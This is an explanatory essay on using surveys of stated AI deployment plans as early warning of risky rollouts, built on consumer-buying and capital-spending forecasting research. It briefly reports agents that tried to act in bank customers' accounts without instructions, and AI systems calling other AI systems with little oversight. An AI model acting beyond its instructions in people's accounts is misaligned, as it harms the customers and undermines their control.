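# Can surveys of stated deployment plans give early warning of risky AI rollouts?

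## What a survey of deployment plans is and how to judge one

In a survey of deployment plans, the people who decide where to use AI systems report what they plan to do and by when. Governments, researchers and some AI companies' own staff would like to use the answers as early warning of risky uses, much as manufacturers have long used surveys of households' buying plans to anticipate sales. A typical question might be: "Within the next six months, will your organisation let an AI agent make payments without a person approving each one?" An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks with limited human direction.

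*Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that JPMorganChase, Citigroup, Bank of America and Charles Schwab all said within one week in October 2026 that outside agents could not move customers' money. Schwab was blocking Muse, Meta's AI system, dozens of times a week. But Schwab was also rolling out its own tool, Charley, and JPMorgan was building one called Smart Cash sweep. A bank's honest answer to the payments question could therefore depend on whose agent the respondent has in mind. To be usable, the question has to specify whose agent it means, what kind of payment it covers and what counts as approval, so that two people looking at the same firm six months later would agree on whether the event had happened.

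### Intentions, expectations, announcements and commitments

An intention is a respondent's statement that they plan to do something within a stated period. An expectation is a respondent's estimate of what they will do, including things they have not planned. Green and Armstrong (2012), in *Demand Forecasting*, give the example of someone who has no intention of visiting the dentist in the next six months but puts the chance above zero because a tooth may start to hurt. Similarly, a finance director could have no plan to use unattended payments but estimate a 20% chance of using them, because the firm's accounting software may come with the feature switched on.

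A survey that asks "Do you plan to?" collects intentions, while one that asks "How likely are you to?" collects expectations, often on an 11-point scale from almost no chance to practically certain. Armstrong, Morwitz and Kumar (2000) point out in *Sales Forecasts for Existing Consumer Products and Services* that fewer people choose zero on such a scale than answer "no" when asked whether they plan to do something.

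Yes-or-no answers lose a great deal of information even when respondents are honest and well informed. Manski (1989), in *The Use of Intentions Data to Predict Behavior*, worked out how much. Let *p* be a respondent's true chance of acting, given everything they know on the day of the survey. The sensible answer is "yes" if *p* is above one half and "no" if it is below. People who say yes will then act at least half the time, and people who say no will act at most half the time. So if a share *q* of respondents says yes, the share that acts can lie anywhere between *q*/2 and (1 + *q*)/2. If everyone has a 51% chance of acting, for example, everyone says yes and about half act, even though nobody lied or misjudged their chances. The opposite case is more troubling for early warning, because if no firm says yes, close to half could still go ahead even though they all answered correctly.

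Real answers sometimes fall short of this best case. Manski checked the bounds against a survey of the American high-school class of 1972. Of those who said in 1973 that they expected to be taking vocational or technical courses a year later, only 15 or 16% were doing so, while the bound requires at least half. Asking people for the probability itself avoids the loss of information, if they can give a sensible one.

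A public announcement is a firm's statement to outsiders such as customers, investors, rivals or regulators. It may rest on a detailed plan or on none. The firm chooses when to make it and how to word it, whereas survey respondents all get the same question at about the same time. Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan's chief executive, said in October 2026 that the bank was "not going to allow just any outside agent" in (Dunya News, *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts*, 2026). The remark described a policy and also served as a warning to customers and agent developers.

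A binding commitment goes further than an announcement, because somebody else can penalise the firm for breaking it. For example, a promise that a person will approve every payment is only an announcement in a press release, but it is a commitment in a contract with the firm's bank. Asking what a firm *would* do if it had to commit today is different again, and worse for forecasting, because the answer reflects only what the firm knows now. The forecaster wants to know what the firm will decide later, with information it does not yet have.

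### Who answers, and about what

Deployment means putting an AI system to use, as distinct from building it. AI companies, the firms that develop the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, decide when to release a model and what their own staff may do with it beforehand. A deployer is a business, public body or person that puts an AI system made by others to use, and the payments question is mostly for deployers. Individual developers, who write software with AI models or on top of them, are worth asking separately because a programmer can give an agent broad permissions in an afternoon, even if the employer never had a plan. Each of these groups has only part of the information. An AI company may know what its next model can do but not which customer will connect it to a bank account.

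Public, or external, deployment makes a system available to customers or to anyone. Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, often before any public release. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix and colleagues (2025) expect the most advanced future systems to be used first inside the companies developing them, and think competition may lead those companies to hold back more from the public. If so, a survey that asked only about planned releases would miss the earliest risky uses. The law may not make up for this omission, since it is an open question whether the European Union's AI Act covers internal deployment at all, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025).

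It is hard to judge danger from a bare plan to "use AI agents". The danger depends on five things: the system's capability (what it can do), its autonomy (how long it works before a person looks at the result), its permissions (which accounts, servers and data it can reach), its scale (how many users or transactions it handles), and how weak the safeguards around it are. A system can be risky in one of these ways and not in others. For example, an agent that drafts payments for a clerk to release is a modest risk even if the underlying model is highly capable, while a mediocre model that can send money from ten thousand accounts, with no spending limit and nobody reading the log, is a much larger one.

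Internal deployment can be high on several of these counts at once. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) observes that an internal research system may be able to run code on company servers and change live systems, while a public chatbot can do neither. AI companies often give their own researchers "helpful-only" versions of models, which comply with any request, and may also let AI systems call other AI systems with very little human oversight. Outside customers get metered, logged access with limited permissions.

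Public deployments have weak points of their own. Revell (2026), in *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams*, reported a coalition of banks' warning that shopping agents could expose card details and get ahead of consumer protections. Some bank customers have given agents their login and password, and a person in the industry said in the Dunya News story that a bank cannot then treat the agent's transactions as unauthorised. A questionnaire about payments would need to cover spending limits, logs and liability as well as the plan itself.

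### When a stated plan predicts

People's plans do carry information about what they will do. Green and Armstrong cite a meta-analysis, a pooling of earlier studies, that covered 47 comparisons and more than 10,000 people and found a strong relationship between intentions and behaviour. A later review of ten meta-analyses, with data from over 83,000 people, came to the same conclusion. How far one can lean on that relationship depends on the circumstances. J. Scott Armstrong, a forecasting researcher, drew up a list of six conditions in 1985, which Armstrong and colleagues repeat:

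1. The event matters to the respondent.
2. The respondent has a plan.
3. The respondent can carry the plan out.
4. New information is unlikely to change the plan within the forecast period.
5. The person who answers is the person who decides.
6. The respondent reports the plan truthfully and correctly.

Buying a car within the next year meets most of these for most families. Even so, some families that plan to buy a car don't, and Morwitz (2012), in *Consumers' Purchase Intentions and their Behavior*, gives the ordinary reasons, which are that a buyer loses a job or the maker delays the new model. Other families buy a car without having planned to, because the old one has broken down.

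The payments question is less likely to meet these conditions. A company treasurer may have a detailed plan but be unable to carry it out because the company's bank blocks the agent (condition 3). The company may abandon the plan after bad news, such as the reports in October 2026 that some agents had tried to act in customers' accounts without instructions to do so (condition 4). In a large firm, the questionnaire may go to someone in communications who has never met the people configuring the agent (condition 5). A developer may not plan something as small as ticking the box that lets an agent proceed without asking, in which case the first two conditions both fail. The sixth can fail through honest error or through strategic misreporting, which means misstating a plan to gain some advantage from the statement itself.

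Green and Armstrong judge that surveys of this kind are most likely to be useful when respondents have relevant experience. Errors in the answers are especially large when the situation is new to respondents, as it would be for a firm that has never let software spend money unsupervised. But Green and Armstrong also recommend intention surveys for new products, because there is no sales history to extrapolate. Armstrong's conditions are the test for each of the seven cases that follow, which range from households' plans to buy cars to the notices that some laws require of companies.

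### Scoring the answers

In a hypothetical survey, 200 deployers that don't yet allow unattended payments state in March how likely they are to start allowing them within six months. In September, someone checks which ones did.

| Stated chance of starting | Deployers | Started | Did not start | Share that started |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 5% | 150 | 6 | 144 | 4% |
| About 30% | 30 | 6 | 24 | 20% |
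| About 80% | 20 | 8 | 12 | 40% |
| All | 200 | 20 | 180 | 10% |

The last column gives the conversion rate for each answer, which is the share of people giving that answer who later act. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. It is good in the first row and poor in the third, where deployers who gave themselves an 80% chance of deploying did so 40% of the time.

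Each answer of "about 80%" can be treated as a warning. The hit rate is the share of events that a warning preceded, here 8 of the 20 starts, or 40%. The false-alarm rate is the share of occasions without an event that still had a warning, here 12 of 180, or about 7%. It is easily confused with the false-alarm *ratio*, which CAWCR, an Australian weather-research body, lists separately. The ratio is the share of warnings that no event followed, here 12 of 20, or 60%. When events are rare, most warnings can be wrong even if the false-alarm rate is low.

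Counting the 30% answers as warnings too would raise the hit rate to 70% and the false-alarm rate to 20%. The better threshold depends on how serious a miss is. When misses are serious, as with fog at airports, CAWCR accepts that forecasters may be right to warn too often on purpose.

The table omits lead time, the interval between a warning and the event it warns of. If the survey closes in March and the results reach a regulator in May, a deployer that switched on payments in April counts as a hit, even though the warning arrived too late for the regulator to act on it beforehand. If three of the eight hits were like that, the hit rate for usable warnings would fall from 40% to 25%.

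None of these scores yet shows that the survey was worth running. The minimum standard for comparison is the no-change forecast, which assumes that the next value will equal the latest one. For each deployer in the table, that means "still no unattended payments". With warnings at 80%, the survey classifies 176 of the 200 deployers correctly (88%), while predicting "no" for all of them would classify 180 correctly (90%). DTC's *Verification Statistics for Binary Categorical Forecasts* describes the same problem with Finley's tornado forecasts of 1884, which were 96.6% accurate, although always forecasting "no tornado" would have been 98.2% accurate. Yet Finley's warnings preceded 28 of 51 tornadoes, all of which a constant "no tornado" forecast would have missed. The share of correct forecasts is therefore the wrong score for rare events. A survey improves on the no-change forecast if it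 catches events that the no-change forecast must miss, at a false-alarm rate its users can accept.

Forecasting the total number of starts is a separate task. If 14 deployers started in the previous half-year, the no-change forecast is 14 again. If the true figure turns out to be 20, that forecast has an error of 6. Adding up the stated probabilities in the table gives 32.5, an error of 12.5. Armstrong and colleagues divide the survey's error by the no-change error, averaged over many forecasts, and call the result the relative absolute error. Here it is about 2.1, and anything above 1 means that the survey did worse than the no-change forecast. If an earlier round of the survey had shown conversion rates of 4%, 25% and 50% for the three answers, applying them would give 23.5 starts, an error of 3.5 and a ratio of about 0.6. This correction works only if conversion rates hold steady between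 rounds, and for a new technology there may be no earlier round. Car sales can help show whether real surveys beat the no-change forecast.

Even an accurate forecast of the total may not tell a regulator which firms will deploy. Six of the 20 starts came from the 150 deployers who had put their chance at 5%, and most of the most confident group did not start. Totals are easier to forecast because individual surprises partly cancel, as when one firm drops its plan and another acts without one. This works only if the surprises are largely independent, and Manski warns that a single event affecting everyone can make the total wrong too. AI deployers are exposed to such events because many rely on the same few models and read about the same incidents. AI companies are too few for a total to be much use, so a warning about them has to be right about the individual firm.

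## Households' plans to buy cars

American surveys of buying plans date from 1945, when interviewers also asked about plans to buy cars and appliances in a study of household savings sponsored by the Federal Reserve Board. *Consumer Buying Intentions and Purchase Probability* (Juster 1966) reports that the University of Michigan's Survey Research Center ran the survey every year and that the Census Bureau started a similar one in 1959. Households can put off buying a car, so car sales rise and fall partly independently of income. Forecasters hoped to predict these swings from people's plans.

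Households that planned to buy a car bought one more often than other households, but changes in the share of households with such plans did not reliably forecast sales. F. Thomas Juster, an economist at the National Bureau of Economic Research, thought the problem came from the households that said they had no plan to buy.

### Buyers without a plan

Let *q* be the share of households that say they plan to buy, *r* the share of those households that then do, and *s* the share of all other households that buy anyway. The share of all households that buy is then

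*x* = *qr* + (1 − *q*)*s*.

A survey of plans measures only *q*, so the forecaster has to assume that the conversion rates *r* and *s* stay the same. Juster found that the second term, purchases by people without a plan, usually accounted for most sales and most of the change in sales over time. Each household that says no is unlikely to buy, but there are many of them. Suppose 10% of households say yes and half of those buy. If *s* rises from 10% to 12%, sales rise by 13% even though the survey answers stay the same.

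In an earlier book, *Anticipations and Purchases*, Juster (1964) argued that people say yes to a question about buying plans when their chance of buying seems high enough for the wording of the question. Someone with a 20% chance says no, and may well say no again after a pay rise lifts the chance to 40%. Juster therefore proposed asking people for the probability itself.

In July 1964, Census Bureau interviewers went back to a sample of about 800 households, most of them within days of the usual questions about plans, and asked how likely it was that someone in the family would buy a car within 6, 12 and 24 months. People answered from a card showing an eleven-point scale, now known as the Juster scale. Zero stood for "no chance, almost no chance (1 in 100)", five for "fairly good possibility (5 in 10)" and ten for "certain, practically certain (99 in 100)".

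The wording of the card affected people's answers. In a pilot in a Detroit suburb, only the midpoint of the card had a number, "50-50", and suspiciously many people chose it, sometimes because the interviewer suggested it. This cluster of answers disappeared once every point had its own odds. Other researchers had tried a card headed "Plan-o-meter", which ran from "no plans at all" upwards, and had learned no more from it than from ordinary questions about plans. Juster thought this was because people without a plan would choose zero on such a card, however likely they were to buy.

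When interviewers returned in January 1965, the households they reached had made 67 car purchases. Households that had said in July that they definitely, probably or might buy within a year made 25 of these, those that had answered "don't know" made 10, and those that had said no made 32. Armstrong and colleagues cite Juster for the finding that people who had reported no plan make most purchases. This is true in this sample only if the "don't knows" count as having no plan.

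The new scale was most useful for distinguishing among households that had answered no to the question about plans. Of 300 such households, 180 also put their chance of buying at zero for all three periods, and they bought 8 cars, a rate of 4%. The other 120 gave at least one answer above zero and bought 24 cars, a rate of 20%.

Treating each kind of answer as a warning gives the following comparison, worked out from Juster's counts for the 451 households in the analysis.

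| Answer in July 1964 treated as a warning | Share of households giving it | Share of purchases they made by January |
|---|---|---|
| Definitely, probably or might buy within 12 months | 15% | 37% |
| The same, or "don't know" | 25% | 52% |
| Chance above zero within 6 months | 24% | 58% |
| Chance above zero within 12 months | 34% | 73% |
| Chance above zero within 24 months | 53% | 88% |

The improvement looks modest compared with the middle rows. Counting "don't know" answers as warnings raises the hit rate most of the way to that of the six-month scale, while flagging about the same number of households. The 24-month question catches nearly all the purchases, but it flags more than half of all households.

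The table ignores the size of the stated chance, which accounts for much of the scale's value. Stated chances explained about 17% of the variation in who bought a car, compared with 9% for answers about plans, and using both was no better than using stated chances alone.

Explaining 17% of the variation is better than it sounds. A household either buys a car or doesn't, so even perfect answers would leave most of the variation unexplained. If half of all households had a 10% chance of buying, the other half had a 50% chance, and everyone reported their chance exactly, their answers would explain only 19% of the variation.

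Households understated their chances of buying a car. The average stated chance of buying within six months was 12%, but 17% of households bought one, even though strikes that autumn had made new cars scarce. The 12-month answers also predicted purchases over the next six months better than the six-month answers did. People seem to buy sooner than they expect to. These results cover one product in one unusual half-year, but they suggest that anyone who wants six months' warning should also ask about plans for the next year or two.

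### How much a yes or no can tell

Manski's bounds follow from the same equation, assuming people say yes only when their chance of buying is at least one half. If 22% of households say yes, the share that buys is between 11% (when *r* is ½ and *s* is 0) and 61% (when *r* is 1 and *s* is ½).

The gap is 50 percentage points for every value of *q*. A larger sample does not narrow it, because the gap comes from what a one-word answer leaves out.

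The assumption that people use a cut-off of one half is doubtful. Juster noted in 1964 that some people may say they "plan" to buy when they have only thought about it and their chance of buying is perhaps one in four. If everyone used a cut-off *c* instead of one half, the share that buys would lie between *cq* and *q* + (1 − *q*)*c*. With *c* at one quarter and 22% saying yes, that range is 5.5% to 41.5%. A forecaster who doesn't know whether people used one quarter or one half can't rule out anything from 5.5% to 61%.

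Plans to have children test the bounds over longer periods. In a 1970 American survey, 66% of the women who intended to have more children had done so by 1975, as had 12% of those who did not intend to. Both figures are within the bounds. Interviewers also asked those who wanted another child whether they intended to have it within two years. Only 41% of those who said yes had a child in that time, compared with 29% of those who said no. The 41% is below the bounds' minimum of one half. These women predicted whether they would have a child much better than when, which is a problem for a warning system because it needs the date.

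Questions about quantities have a similar weakness. *Using intentions to predict fertility* reports that childless American women intended, on average, to have more children than they later had, and notes that this need not mean they made a mistake. A woman might have a 40% chance of having two children, a 30% chance of one and a 30% chance of none. If asked for a single number, she would sensibly say two, the most likely number, but the average for women like her is 1.1. A company asked how many AI agents it will run next year could overstate the number in the same way.

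Two kinds of extra data narrow the range. One is past conversion rates. If 50% of those who said yes last year bought a car, as did 10% of those who said no, then applying those rates to a survey where 22% say yes this year gives a single forecast of 0.22 × 50% + 0.78 × 10%, or 18.8%.

The other approach is to ask people for a probability. If people know their own chances of buying, the average of their answers forecasts the share who will buy, with no cut-off needed. Juster's households gave an average probability of 12%, but 17% bought, so in practice probabilities also need correcting against an earlier round of the survey. Both approaches require going back to respondents to find out what they did.

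### Plans against last year's sales

A forecaster who already has sales figures may not need a survey, so Armstrong and colleagues compared forecasts from surveys of buying plans with forecasts from past sales alone. They did this for cars in France and the United States and for wireless telephone subscriptions in the United States. They expected buying plans to improve forecasts less for wireless service than for cars, because wireless service was new and changing fast.

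They turned the answers into forecasts in four ways, each of which needs data from an earlier round:

1. Take last period's conversion rate for every answer on the scale, and apply it to the share of people giving that answer now.
2. Do the same with only two groups, people who intend to buy and people who don't. This throws away detail, but the two rates are steadier because each rests on more people.
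3. Take the average stated intention, expressed as a number between 0 and 1, and subtract last period's bias, meaning the amount by which the average intention exceeded the share that bought.
4. Use a formula derived by Albert Bemmaor, in which people may change their minds after the survey, and those who intend to buy may do so more or less readily than those who don't.

These methods can disagree even with identical data. Suppose that last year 18% of people said yes. Half of them bought, as did 10% of the rest, so 17.2% of everybody bought. This year 22% say yes. Applying the two conversion rates gives 18.8%, as before. The third method subtracts last year's bias of 0.8 points from 22% and gives 21.2%. It assumes that if four more people in a hundred say yes, four more will buy. The conversion rates give a smaller increase because half of those four won't buy and some of them would have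 bought anyway.

Bemmaor's formula is

share buying = *m* × [1 + (*a* − *b*) × *d* × *n*].

Here *m* is the average true intention, *d* measures how widely intentions are spread, and *n* is the share of people who truly don't intend to buy. The chance that someone changes their mind is *a* for people who truly don't intend to buy and *b* for people who do. If those who don't intend to buy are more likely to change their minds, the forecast goes up.

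The researchers used a no-change forecast as the benchmark for cars because car sales had no clear trend. For wireless subscriptions, which were growing, they added half of the past growth rate to the last figure. The last three columns give the relative absolute error, which is 1.00 for the no-change forecast.

| Purchase | People asked per round | Months ahead | Forecasts | Past sales | Average of the four methods | Four methods combined |
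|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US cars, 1961–65 | 4,000–12,000 | 12 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| French cars, 1977–88 | 2,190–2,890 | 14 | 10 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| US cars, 1987–89 | 125,000–139,000 | 6 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| US wireless, 1993–96 | 100 | 2 | 24 | 0.96 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| US wireless, 1993–96 | 100 | 3 | 12 | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| US wireless, 1993–96 | 100 | 6 | 8 | 0.97 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
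| US wireless, 1993–96 | 100 | 12 | 4 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.74 |

All four methods beat past sales in every row, though the third barely did for French cars, at 0.97. Bemmaor's formula was the most accurate, or tied for most accurate, in every row, which the researchers had not predicted. The simple average of all four forecasts had errors about one-third lower than those of forecasts based on past sales. Most of that gain came from using the survey, since combining the forecasts improved on the typical single method by only about 5.5%.

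For cars, the forecast errors were small in absolute terms. About a fifth of the French households bought a car each year, and the no-change forecast was off by 3.3% of the number of buyers. Combining the four survey forecasts reduced the error to below 2.5%. Surprisingly, intentions improved forecasts for wireless service about as much as for cars, even though the product was new. This is mildly encouraging for surveys about AI, although the wireless forecasts also used earlier survey rounds.

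### A survey that did worse than past sales

Lee, Elango and Schnaars had reached the opposite conclusion in 1997, in the only earlier study of this question that Armstrong and colleagues could find. They used the buying plans that the Conference Board, an American business research group, collected from about 3,000 households a month. They found very little support for using these plans as a forecasting tool for either cars or houses.

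Armstrong and colleagues tried to resolve the disagreement by swapping methods. When they applied Lee's approach to their own data, plans still gave better forecasts than past sales. Only their third method could be applied to Lee's data, and there past sales gave better forecasts for all six products (new, used and all cars, and new, existing and all houses). The disagreement therefore comes from the data.

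The Conference Board's data differed in several ways. Its interviewers offered only "yes", "no" and "maybe" as answers. They also never checked who had gone on to buy, so Lee had to compare respondents' plans with national sales, and nobody could calculate conversion rates. Armstrong and colleagues also suggest that 3,000 households were too few, given how small a share buys a car or a house in six months. That explanation looks weak, since the French surveys were slightly smaller and the wireless ones had 100 people each.

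Following the same people probably matters most, but it may also have made the favourable results look better than they should. The share of French households buying a car changed by about 0.66 percentage points from one year to the next. With roughly 2,500 households in each sample, chance differences between samples could alone produce changes of that size if the samples were drawn afresh each year. A sample that happens to include many families already shopping for a car will show both more plans and more purchases, which helps the survey forecast but not a no-change forecast based on last year's sample. For wireless service, Armstrong and colleagues checked the forecasts against subscriptions among other households and against figures for the whole market, and plans still did better than past sales. They report no such check for cars.

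The two studies thus support somewhat different uses. The evidence is good for predicting what the surveyed people or firms will do, provided that someone follows up with them, but much less settled for predicting a national total from a survey whose respondents nobody contacts again.

### New products, long horizons and other behaviour

Psychologists have measured the link between intention and behaviour far beyond shopping. In *The Theory of Reasoned Action* (1988), Sheppard, Hartwick and Warshaw pooled results for 87 behaviours and found an average correlation of 0.53, which means that intentions explained 28% of the variation in behaviour. That is high for a yes-or-no outcome. The correlation was only 0.44 in the imaginary example above, even though everyone reported their chances perfectly. But the average hides large differences between behaviours, and a correlation doesn't measure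 bias, because it would stay the same if everyone overstated their chances by the same amount.

Some of the differences are systematic. *When Do Purchase Intentions Predict Sales?* (Morwitz, Steckel and Gupta, 1997) found that intentions track purchases more closely for existing products than for new ones, and over short periods than over long ones. The wireless results only partly fit the second finding. The 12-month forecasts were the worst, but the six-month forecasts improved on forecasts based on past sales more than the two-month forecasts did.

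The relationship between stated intentions and purchases also depends on the kind of product. Kalwani and Silk (1982), in *On the Reliability and Predictive Validity of Purchase Intention Measures*, found that purchases of durable goods rose linearly with stated intention. For branded packaged goods there was a threshold, so the change in purchases associated with one step up the scale differed between the bottom and the top. Where there is such a threshold, applying a single correction to the average answer will mislead, and each answer needs its own conversion rate.

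Sun and Morwitz (2010), in *Stated intentions and purchase behavior*, note that people often exaggerate their future demand for new products, especially high-tech ones, and overstate their intentions to do what seems desirable. Even an honest intention can fail because acting on it proves harder than expected, for example when the product is out of stock. Sun and Morwitz add that these errors do not all cancel out across respondents, so the average intention still differs from the share who buy. Managers who feel they ought to be using AI agents might well overstate their plans. If regulators dislike the use in question, managers would instead feel pressure to understate them.

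### Asking changes what people do

A survey can also change the behaviour it measures. Morwitz, Johnson and Schmittlein (1993) compared households that had been asked whether they intended to buy a car with similar households that had not. Being asked raised the share that bought a car in the following six months by more than a third. The question probably brings an existing inclination to mind, and some people then act on it.

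Chandon, Morwitz and Reinartz studied in 2005 how this affects the accuracy of surveys. They used surveyed consumers' answers to estimate the intentions of similar consumers who had not been surveyed. Then they compared how well estimated intentions matched later purchases in the surveyed and unsurveyed groups. Across three field studies, the correlation between estimated intentions and purchases was on average 58% higher among surveyed consumers. The researchers call this self-generated validity, because taking the survey makes people's later purchases match their answers more often.

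The effect could explain much of the apparent success of intention surveys. If all the studies behind the 0.53 average were inflated to the same degree, the correlation for people who were not surveyed would be about 0.34. This is only an illustration, because the 58% comes from purchases and the 87 behaviours included many that were not purchases. Still, conversion rates from a panel of regular respondents may be too high for people outside it.

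A survey meant to warn of risky uses may also encourage them. A finance director who had never thought of letting an agent pay bills unattended might look into it after answering a questionnaire about it. According to Sun and Morwitz, the 1993 study found a smaller effect among people with more experience of the product, which suggests that the effect would be largest for a new technology. Researchers can measure it by leaving a random group of firms out of the first round and later comparing their behaviour with that of the surveyed firms. Few studies of buying plans have included such a group.

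## Companies' plans for capital spending

Capital spending is money that a company spends on things that last for years, such as factories, machinery and data centres. Plans for it meet Armstrong's conditions better than most plans do. The sums matter, and managers normally start the year with a capital budget. *Capital Budgeting Uncertainty and Misallocation* treats departures from that budget as costly in themselves. Friend and Bronfenbrenner (1955), in *Plant and Equipment Programs and their Realization*, add that a company may already have placed orders or arranged loans by the time it reports a plan, and that managers are reluctant to reopen a decision that took effort to reach. The people who answer the surveys are often finance executives who helped to set the budget. If stated plans predict capital spending badly, they are unlikely to do better for something as easily changed as an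 AI agent's permissions.

### The Commerce Department's survey

From 1947 to June 1994, the US government asked companies about their spending plans. According to the Census Bureau, which ran the survey in its last years, the questionnaire went to 8,000 large companies each quarter and to another 7,000 once a year. Companies reported what they had spent in the last quarter and what they planned to spend in each of the next three. Early each year they also gave a figure for the whole year.

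*The Structure and Realization of Business Investment Anticipations* (Foss and Natrella, 1960) compared the annual plans with actual spending. The table shows percentage changes from the year before.

| Year | Planned change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 | +15% | +34% |
| 1948 | +15% | +19% |
| 1949 | −5% | −6% |
| 1950 | −11% | +2% |
| 1951 | +29% | +24% |
| 1952 | +4% | +3% |
| 1953 | +2% | +7% |
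| 1954 | −4% | −5% |
| 1955 | +1% | +7% |
| 1956 | +22% | +22% |
| 1957 | +6% | +5% |

Actual spending came within 3% of the plan in seven of the eleven years. The plans missed by about 5 percentage points on average, while a no-change forecast would have missed by about 12, which gives a relative absolute error of 0.42. None of the car surveys did as well. *Investment Plans and Stock Returns* (Lamont, 2000) also found that, over the longer period from 1948 to 1993, plans at the start of the year explained more than three-quarters of the variation in annual investment growth, after inflation.

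The plans predicted spending well partly because companies sent them in between mid-January and mid-March, when some of the year's spending had already happened. Friend and Bronfenbrenner found that projecting the year from actual first-quarter spending worked nearly as well, though a forecaster has to wait another quarter for those figures.

### Turning points

Companies expected to cut spending in 1949 and 1954, and they did. This is encouraging because extrapolating a trend can't predict a change of direction, but both declines were mild. In 1950 companies planned a cut of 11% and spending rose by 2%, partly because the Korean War broke out that summer. A forecast of no change would have been much more accurate that year.

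Companies' plans also failed to predict a fall in investment during a serious recession. *Business Plans Increase in Capital Spending in the First Half of 1982* (1981), a release from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, reported that in late 1981 companies planned to spend 6.1% more in the first half of 1982 than in the second half of 1981. The bureau estimated that this would be a slight increase after inflation. The economy was already in recession, and real business investment fell in 1982.

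Asking companies again during the year helps, as in 1950, when their quarterly answers showed the second-half surge before it happened. For 1992, companies planned a 5.4% rise before the year began, then 4.7% in the spring and 4.3% in the summer, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Firms Cut Spending Plans to 4.3% for ’92* (1992). Small revisions may not reflect a real change in plans, though. In the survey that replaced the old one, the planned rise for 1995 went from 7% to 9%, but those figures had margins of error of four and three percentage points, respectively, according to the Census Bureau's *Business Investment and Plans 1993 to 1995* (1995).

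### Accurate totals from inaccurate firms

Individual companies' plans were much less accurate than the totals. In 1956 manufacturers as a group spent within 1% of what they had planned, but only 30% of them came within 20% of their own plans. Levine (1960) reports in *Capital Expenditures Forecasts by Individual Firms* that close to half of the companies in the Commerce survey missed their plans by 40% or more in 1949.

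In a typical year, 48% of large manufacturers spent within 20% of what they had planned, compared with 22% of small ones. Large companies more often build whole new plants, which require long planning and firm commitments. They usually spent less than planned on their biggest programmes, whereas companies of every size overspent when they had planned only minor investment. Friend and Bronfenbrenner think companies left many small purchases, and anything they weren't sure of buying, out of their plans.

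Levine's way of writing this down resembles Juster's equation for car buyers. Let *P* be the spending a company has planned when it answers, *g* the fraction of that plan it carries out, and *U* the spending it decides on afterwards. Actual spending is then

*A* = *gP* + *U*.

If a company plans to spend $100 million, drops $10 million of projects and adds $10 million of new ones, its total spending matches its plan even though a tenth of it was unplanned. This matters to a regulator worried about one particular project, though not to a forecaster who only wants the total.

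Levine also complains that the questionnaires mixed up plans and expectations. The Commerce survey asked for "anticipated" spending but defined it by "present planning". Some respondents may have reported only projects with signed contracts, others everything in the budget, and others their best guess at total spending. A forecaster needs to know which figure they gave, because *U* must be added to a plan but is already included in a best guess.

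### The survey of finance chiefs

Duke University started a newer survey of chief financial officers (CFOs) in 1996, and the Federal Reserve Banks of Richmond and Atlanta joined in 2020. Since 1998, the survey has regularly asked CFOs by what percentage they expect their company's capital spending to change over the next 12 months compared with the previous 12.

Gennaioli, Ma and Shleifer (2016), in *Expectations and Investment*, compared these answers with later investment. They had 57 quarters of data on the average answer, weighted by company revenue, and 1,133 observations of individual companies from 2005 to 2012. The correlation between average planned growth and actual growth in national business investment was 0.78, so plans accounted for about 61% of the variation. That is a strong result for a survey whose respondents make up a small part of the economy. However, each answer covers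 a year and so overlaps with the next three, which means the 57 quarters contain only about 14 separate years of data.

The same researchers found a likely reason plans go wrong at turning points. CFOs who expect profits to grow faster plan to invest more, by about 0.6 percentage points for each extra point of expected profit growth. But their profit forecasts are too optimistic after good years and too pessimistic after bad ones. When profits over the past year were higher by 1% of assets, profit growth over the next year was about 12 percentage points lower on average, but CFOs expected it to be only 3 points lower.

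Stock analysts make similar mistakes about profits, so these errors are shared, and adding up many firms' answers doesn't cancel them out. The errors probably don't come from a wish to look good, since the survey never publishes individual answers. Gennaioli and colleagues did not measure how much investment the mistaken forecasts caused, but companies that expect good times to last will tend to plan too much spending just before a downturn.

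The internet appendix to *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) compares the same panel's year-ahead forecasts for revenue, selling prices, unit costs and wages with the results CFOs later reported. Averaged within 14 industries for each year from 2022 to 2025, the forecasts closely matched the results. This supports the panel's general competence, but the comparison leaves out capital spending, and averaging by industry hides individual firms' errors. The forecasts also missed the strong recovery in revenue in 2021, another turning point.

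The researchers needed this check because they use the survey to study firms' plans to adopt AI. But their sample represents typical companies, and Baslandze and colleagues set aside the small group of firms that build AI infrastructure. For those firms, the best available plans are the forecasts they give investors.

### What four technology companies said they would spend

Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft and Meta build many of the data centres that run AI. Each gives investors a public forecast of its capital spending, known as guidance. The table compares the guidance for 2025 with actual spending, in billions of dollars. The figures come from the companies' results announcements, their calls with investors and, for Microsoft's first figure, a company blog post.

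| Company | Start of 2025 | Revisions | Actual | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | about 105 | about 118 (July), about 125 (October) | about 131 | +25% |
| Alphabet | about 75 | about 85 (July), 91–93 (October) | 91 | +22% |
| Meta | 60–65 | 64–72 (April), 66–72 (July), 70–72 (October) | 72 | +16% from the midpoint |
| Microsoft (year to June 2025) | about 80 | none | 88 | not comparable |

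The table's figures for Amazon and Microsoft are not directly comparable. Amazon gave no annual figure in February 2025 but said its spending in the latest quarter, $26.3 billion, was a reasonable guide to the rate for the year. It also subtracts some sale proceeds and incentives from its guidance, so its true error is slightly smaller than the table shows. Microsoft's $80 billion covered only AI data centres, while the $88 billion covers all its capital spending. Microsoft gave the $80 billion figure when half of its financial year had already passed.

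The other three companies all spent more than they had said they would. Their guidance was much more accurate than assuming no change from 2024, with a relative absolute error of about 0.43, almost the same as for the Commerce survey's first eleven years. But it was less accurate overall than assuming that each company's spending would grow by the same percentage as it did in 2024. That assumption gives about $131 billion for Amazon, $85 billion for Alphabet and $55 billion for Meta. Its combined error is less than half that of the guidance, although the guidance was closer for Meta.

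Guidance for 2026 started much higher and soon rose again.

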